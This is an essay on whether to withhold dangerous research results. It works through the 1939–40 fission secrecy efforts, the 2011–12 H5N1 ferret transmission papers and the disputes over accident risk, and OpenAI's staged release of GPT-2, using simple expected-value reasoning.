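Silence could not have kept Germany from taking an interest in fission, because German chemists had discovered it. But scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September, so Szilard's pact had to last only about five months before wartime censorship took over. If outsiders would have found the neutron count at an average rate of once a year (an invented figure), silence had a 66% chance of lasting that long.

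Weart's judgment that the effort "failed disastrously" seems too strong, because Germany never built a working reactor, let alone a bomb, and the same French paper also set Britain to work. In Britain in the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 could be isolated for a bomb. Someone who wanted the Allies to stay ahead of Germany would have had to weigh an earlier start for the Allies against an earlier start for Germany.

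### How the Americans went silent in 1940

Szilard next turned to the American government. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* describes how he helped Albert Einstein write a warning to President Roosevelt, who responded by creating a committee on uranium. Szilard hoped the committee would also deal with secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, since publication mattered more to people who weren't yet well known. In the running example, the payment would replace part of the fixed benefit, *k*. The committee did very little. In April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

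By then Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay a paper of his own, which concluded that a reactor made of uranium and graphite had a strong chance of working. He also used the paper as leverage. A letter from Einstein that reached the White House warned that the paper would be published unless somebody delayed it. Szilard's confidence came partly from the open publication he opposed. A paper by Joliot's team had shown him that a reactor using ordinary water came close to working, so he thought one using graphite should succeed.

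The graphite would serve as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. A moderator is useless if it absorbs too many neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and the number was very small. Szilard suggested keeping it secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had chosen publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi to withhold the result, and Fermi did.

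In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper about how uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would behave in a reactor. He predicted that some of it would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner didn't realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb, and neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of it. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper by implying that there was an official move to withhold such work.

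Less than three weeks later, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had observed the first and most essential step in the process Turner predicted. They hadn't seen any connection with fission, so a promise among people who understood the danger gave them no reason to withhold their result. Their letter made Turner's idea easier to guess for anyone who did see the connection, so withholding his paper now gave less protection.

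The letter brought protests from as far away as Britain, and it helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, complete the effort Szilard had begun. Breit had just joined a division of the National Research Council, and he used the position to write to journal editors and propose that they send papers on fission to his committee. The committee would clear the harmless papers for publication and circulate the rest to a few people. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the arrangement covered all American work on fission, without any government involvement.

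Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed in 1939, but German troops were now overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had an easier job because he needed the consent of a few editors instead of every laboratory in four countries, and he didn't need Joliot's.

The quantities at each choice looked roughly like this (these are judgments, not measurements):

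| Choice | Race probability (*r*) | Marginal contribution (*m*) | What silence might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French report of neutrons, March 1939 | Uncertain, with no state programme yet | High, since the only close rival might have waited | A delay of weeks or months |
| French neutron count, April 1939 | Raised by the paper itself | Fairly high while the others held back | Later approaches to governments |
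| Carbon measurement, spring 1940 | Close to 1 | Historians disagree | Perhaps Germany's choice of moderator |
| Turner's paper, May 1940 | Close to 1 | High, then lower after the Berkeley letter | A later German or Soviet interest in plutonium |

### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon was hardly usable. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. If Fermi's number had been public, Bothe could have checked his own against it. Halban and Kowarski, who had fled to England, made a similar overestimate, but in time they could compare it with Fermi's number.

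Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the idea that Bothe's mistake kept Germany from building a reactor. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that American and German physicists had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their results wrong by about a fifth. After correction, Bothe's graphite still absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite, because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right to call German graphite impractical, although he was wrong about carbon.

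In their account, the Americans succeeded mainly because they had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's best manufacturer had used imported American coke until January 1940 and then had to use poorer substitutes. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary of this research, says that Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's. If so, the 1940 measurement hadn't settled the matter even for the people who knew about it.

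This makes *m* for the graphite secret much smaller than the usual story implies, but not zero. Fermi's number would have told German scientists that the fault lay in impurities and not in carbon itself. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment, though Bothe apparently never learned of it directly. A published American value would have made Hanle's finding harder to overlook. Germany would then still have needed purer graphite by the ton. (A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity in 1940.)

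Suppose there was a 50% chance that the Germans would have looked for purer graphite after seeing the number, and a 20% chance that they would then have found enough. Publication would then have had a 10% chance of giving them a usable moderator, which is more than enough to justify withholding one number during a war. So keeping it secret was probably a good decision even if, as Park and colleagues' work suggests, it made no difference.

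The secrecy also kept useful information from allies. The French scientists in England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Weart notes that the American result could have led them to a different approach as well.

### The physicist who noticed the silence

According to a well-known story, American secrecy about fission research alerted the Soviet Union to the bomb project it was meant to hide. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without neutrons striking it. In early 1942 he looked through foreign journals for reactions to this work. He found that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

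Flerov did write to Stalin, and his inference was correct. The letter's effect is much less clear, because Soviet spies had obtained details of British plans in 1941, which were far better evidence than a gap in a journal. The story shows that a sudden silence can raise *r*, but not that this one caused the Soviet programme. Still, Breit's committee was trying to stay ahead of Germany, and a German physicist could have drawn the same conclusion as Flerov. The committee made the gap less obvious by letting the harmless papers through.

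### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Seventy years later, two groups of virologists got a result that was alarming in itself. They were studying H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but didn't spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each found that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans.

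The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers before publication. The board could only make recommendations, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes. In December 2011 it advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. Board members said this was the first such recommendation, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous and that the members worried mainly about deliberate misuse.

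In effect, the board treated the danger as a data hazard. It wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but didn't want anyone to get the instructions for making the adapted virus.

In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The board met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications.

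The majority gave three main reasons. The revised papers didn't seem to enable anyone to make a highly deadly virus that spreads through the air between mammals. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help people watch for dangerous strains. And censorship by the United States could damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also thought that viruses in nature might evolve differently, in which case looking for the laboratory mutations could distract health officials from more important ones. Much of the promised benefit was a long way off because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

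The change came partly from better information about the virus. MDedge reports that Fouchier told a public meeting in February that his virus was less transmissible and less deadly than the first press reports had suggested. The board also found that redaction wouldn't work. Ken Berns, a member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to get the redacted details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job.

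If the right laboratories can't get a withheld method, the best decision can change even if the danger stays the same. In the running example, publishing without the method was worth 1.0 when it kept half the benefit, compared with −0.2 for publishing everything. If it kept only a fifth of the benefit because those laboratories couldn't get the method, it would be worth −0.44. It would then be worse than publishing everything, and publishing nothing, worth 0, would be better than either.

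Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. Michael Osterholm, a dissenter, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get a reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board said that new information had changed its assessment of risks and benefits, but some of that information was classified, and the published findings contain no probabilities. If each member had given even a rough probability range before and after seeing the new evidence, outsiders could have judged more easily whether the evidence justified the change.

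The board's general rule was also odd. It would restrict a paper that posed a significant near-term risk, or one whose risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. In an expected-value comparison, a large enough benefit can justify any finite harm, and a near-term risk may still be worth taking. In its actual votes, the board seems to have weighed risks against benefits in a more ordinary way.

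The government accepted the advice. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, said the information had clear value for public health and had to reach the people who could use it. Both papers came out within about three months of the board's second vote.

### Once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion?

The debate then shifted from whether to publish this kind of research to whether to do it at all. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of it. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and estimated how many people an accident might kill.

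American records showed 4 accidental infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Together these give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Their result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They give the death toll of the mildest pandemic as 2 million, but their inputs imply about 17 million, which also fits their total of 2,000.)

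Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, reached a very different conclusion from the same records. He calculated that an infection acquired in his laboratory, to which ten people had access, would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Less than 0.0001% |
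| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Both happen, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than 0.000000003% |

The upper estimates in the last row differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier reduced the estimate for the first step by a factor of about 2,000. He lowered the rate about 14-fold by noting that none of the recorded infections involved a virus and by counting worker-years instead of laboratory-years. He then divided it by 10 for his laboratory's extra precautions, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for antiviral drugs. For the second step, he divided by 100 because vaccinated and treated people would give off less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

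Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly all of these factors. They called the factor of 10 for extra precautions arbitrary and made a similar objection to the factor of 100 for quarantine. Vaccines and prompt treatment already protected many workers in the original records, so Fouchier had partly counted that protection twice. They thought drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

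A record of no viral infections also doesn't show that the true rate is tiny. When no infections have been observed, a common rule sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of years observed, which here is 3/2,044, or about 0.15% a year. That is not much lower than the 0.2% Fouchier was trying to replace.

The more basic problem is that he multiplied the safeguards together as if each worked regardless of the others. Several of them depend on someone noticing the accident, and a worker whose infection goes unnoticed gets no drugs and no quarantine. If that happens with one infection in ten, then leaving vaccination aside, the chance of spread can't fall below a tenth of the original 5% to 60%, however well the safeguards work the other nine times. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff wrongly thought dangerous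 material was safe and moved it out of containment, where the laboratory's safety equipment couldn't prevent an accident.

Even someone who is 99% sure that Fouchier is right shouldn't use his estimate as the expected risk. A 1% chance that the true risk is 0.01% per laboratory-year adds one in a million to the expected risk, and that alone is more than 30,000 times his estimate. When a calculated probability is this small, the expected risk depends far more on the chance that the calculation is wrong than on the calculated figure.

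Lipsitch and Inglesby admit that their own range may overstate the risk for laboratories with extra precautions, and the fatality rate alone varies by a factor of 60. Fouchier thought 60% was much too high because doctors miss mild cases, while Lipsitch and Inglesby thought there was little evidence that doctors had missed many. A later assessment, cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the annual chance of a pandemic from accidents in all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1%, much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures than to Fouchier's.

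The use of ferrets also led to a disagreement about benefits. Fouchier argued that a ferret-adapted virus would probably spread less well in people, but that the research was still useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of such strains were dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, but officials who treated the ferret mutations as a warning would be responding to a strain that was not dangerous to people three times out of four.

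These numbers are not enough to determine whether the board was right to approve publication. Lipsitch and Inglesby left the misuse of published information for a separate calculation, and a paper causes accidents only if it leads other people to do more of the work. If one paper led to ten extra laboratory-years, the expected number of additional deaths would be 20,000 under Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and practically zero under Fouchier's. In 2011 the board worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the experiments, but as a secondary concern.

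### GPT-2 and the nine-month wait

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, and said it would not release the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released larger versions in May and August, and gave some outside researchers access so that they could study misuse and detection. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

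Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Another objection was that the paper had already described how GPT-2 worked, so anyone with enough computing power and patience could build a copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had built one and would release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to. In August, the two Brown University students whom Shevlane and Dafoe discuss released their own version, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI said it had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

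This is a mild form of the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy's restraint made little difference once somebody else went ahead. One public copy in six months suggests a λ of about 2 a year, which gives only a 22% chance that nobody else publishes within nine months. OpenAI's *m* was therefore low for anyone who could wait until the end of the summer.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey it reported, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

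OpenAI seems to have foreseen the kind of misuse but misjudged how soon it would matter. In May 2024 it reported stopping five covert influence campaigns that were using its later, much more capable models, and said none appeared to have gained much of an audience from using them.

The wait may still have been justified. The full model wasn't public for most of the period in which OpenAI looked for misuse, and people who run fake accounts try not to leave evidence. Going nine months without the largest version was a fairly small loss to other researchers. If that loss was 1 unit of harm, and serious misuse would have done 50, the delay was worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of that misuse by more than two percentage points. Whether it did is debatable, because others quickly made copies.

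### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Germany didn't get the bomb, nobody is known to have made a weapon from the bird flu papers, and GPT-2 did little visible harm. These outcomes don't show that the people who wanted to publish were right, because an unlikely disaster usually doesn't happen even when the risk was too high to take.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that releasing a result carries a 1% or a 20% chance of disaster. After the release, nothing happens. The probability that the risk was only 1% rises from 50% to:

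0.99/(0.99 + 0.80) = 55%

A person learns very little from one harmless outcome, and not much more from three. The same is true of bad outcomes. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, and it turned out to be possible, but a careful forecaster who makes ten such estimates should expect one of the events to happen.

The cases are better evidence about which inputs people get wrong. Some errors were excusable. Nobody in early 1939 could have allowed for plutonium, because nobody had thought of it. But the French were wrong about how many laboratories were close behind them, Rabi was wrong about why Goldhaber knew the results, and the flu board recommended redaction before anyone had found a way to share the details. They could have established these facts about other people with a few letters or telephone calls.

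Three famous cases can't show how often such errors occur, because historians don't write about secrets that nobody discovered or worrying papers that everyone ignored. People's memories of what they believed beforehand are also unreliable. The story of Fermi's ten per cent, for example, comes from Szilard, who told it some twenty years later, when everyone knew which of them had been right.
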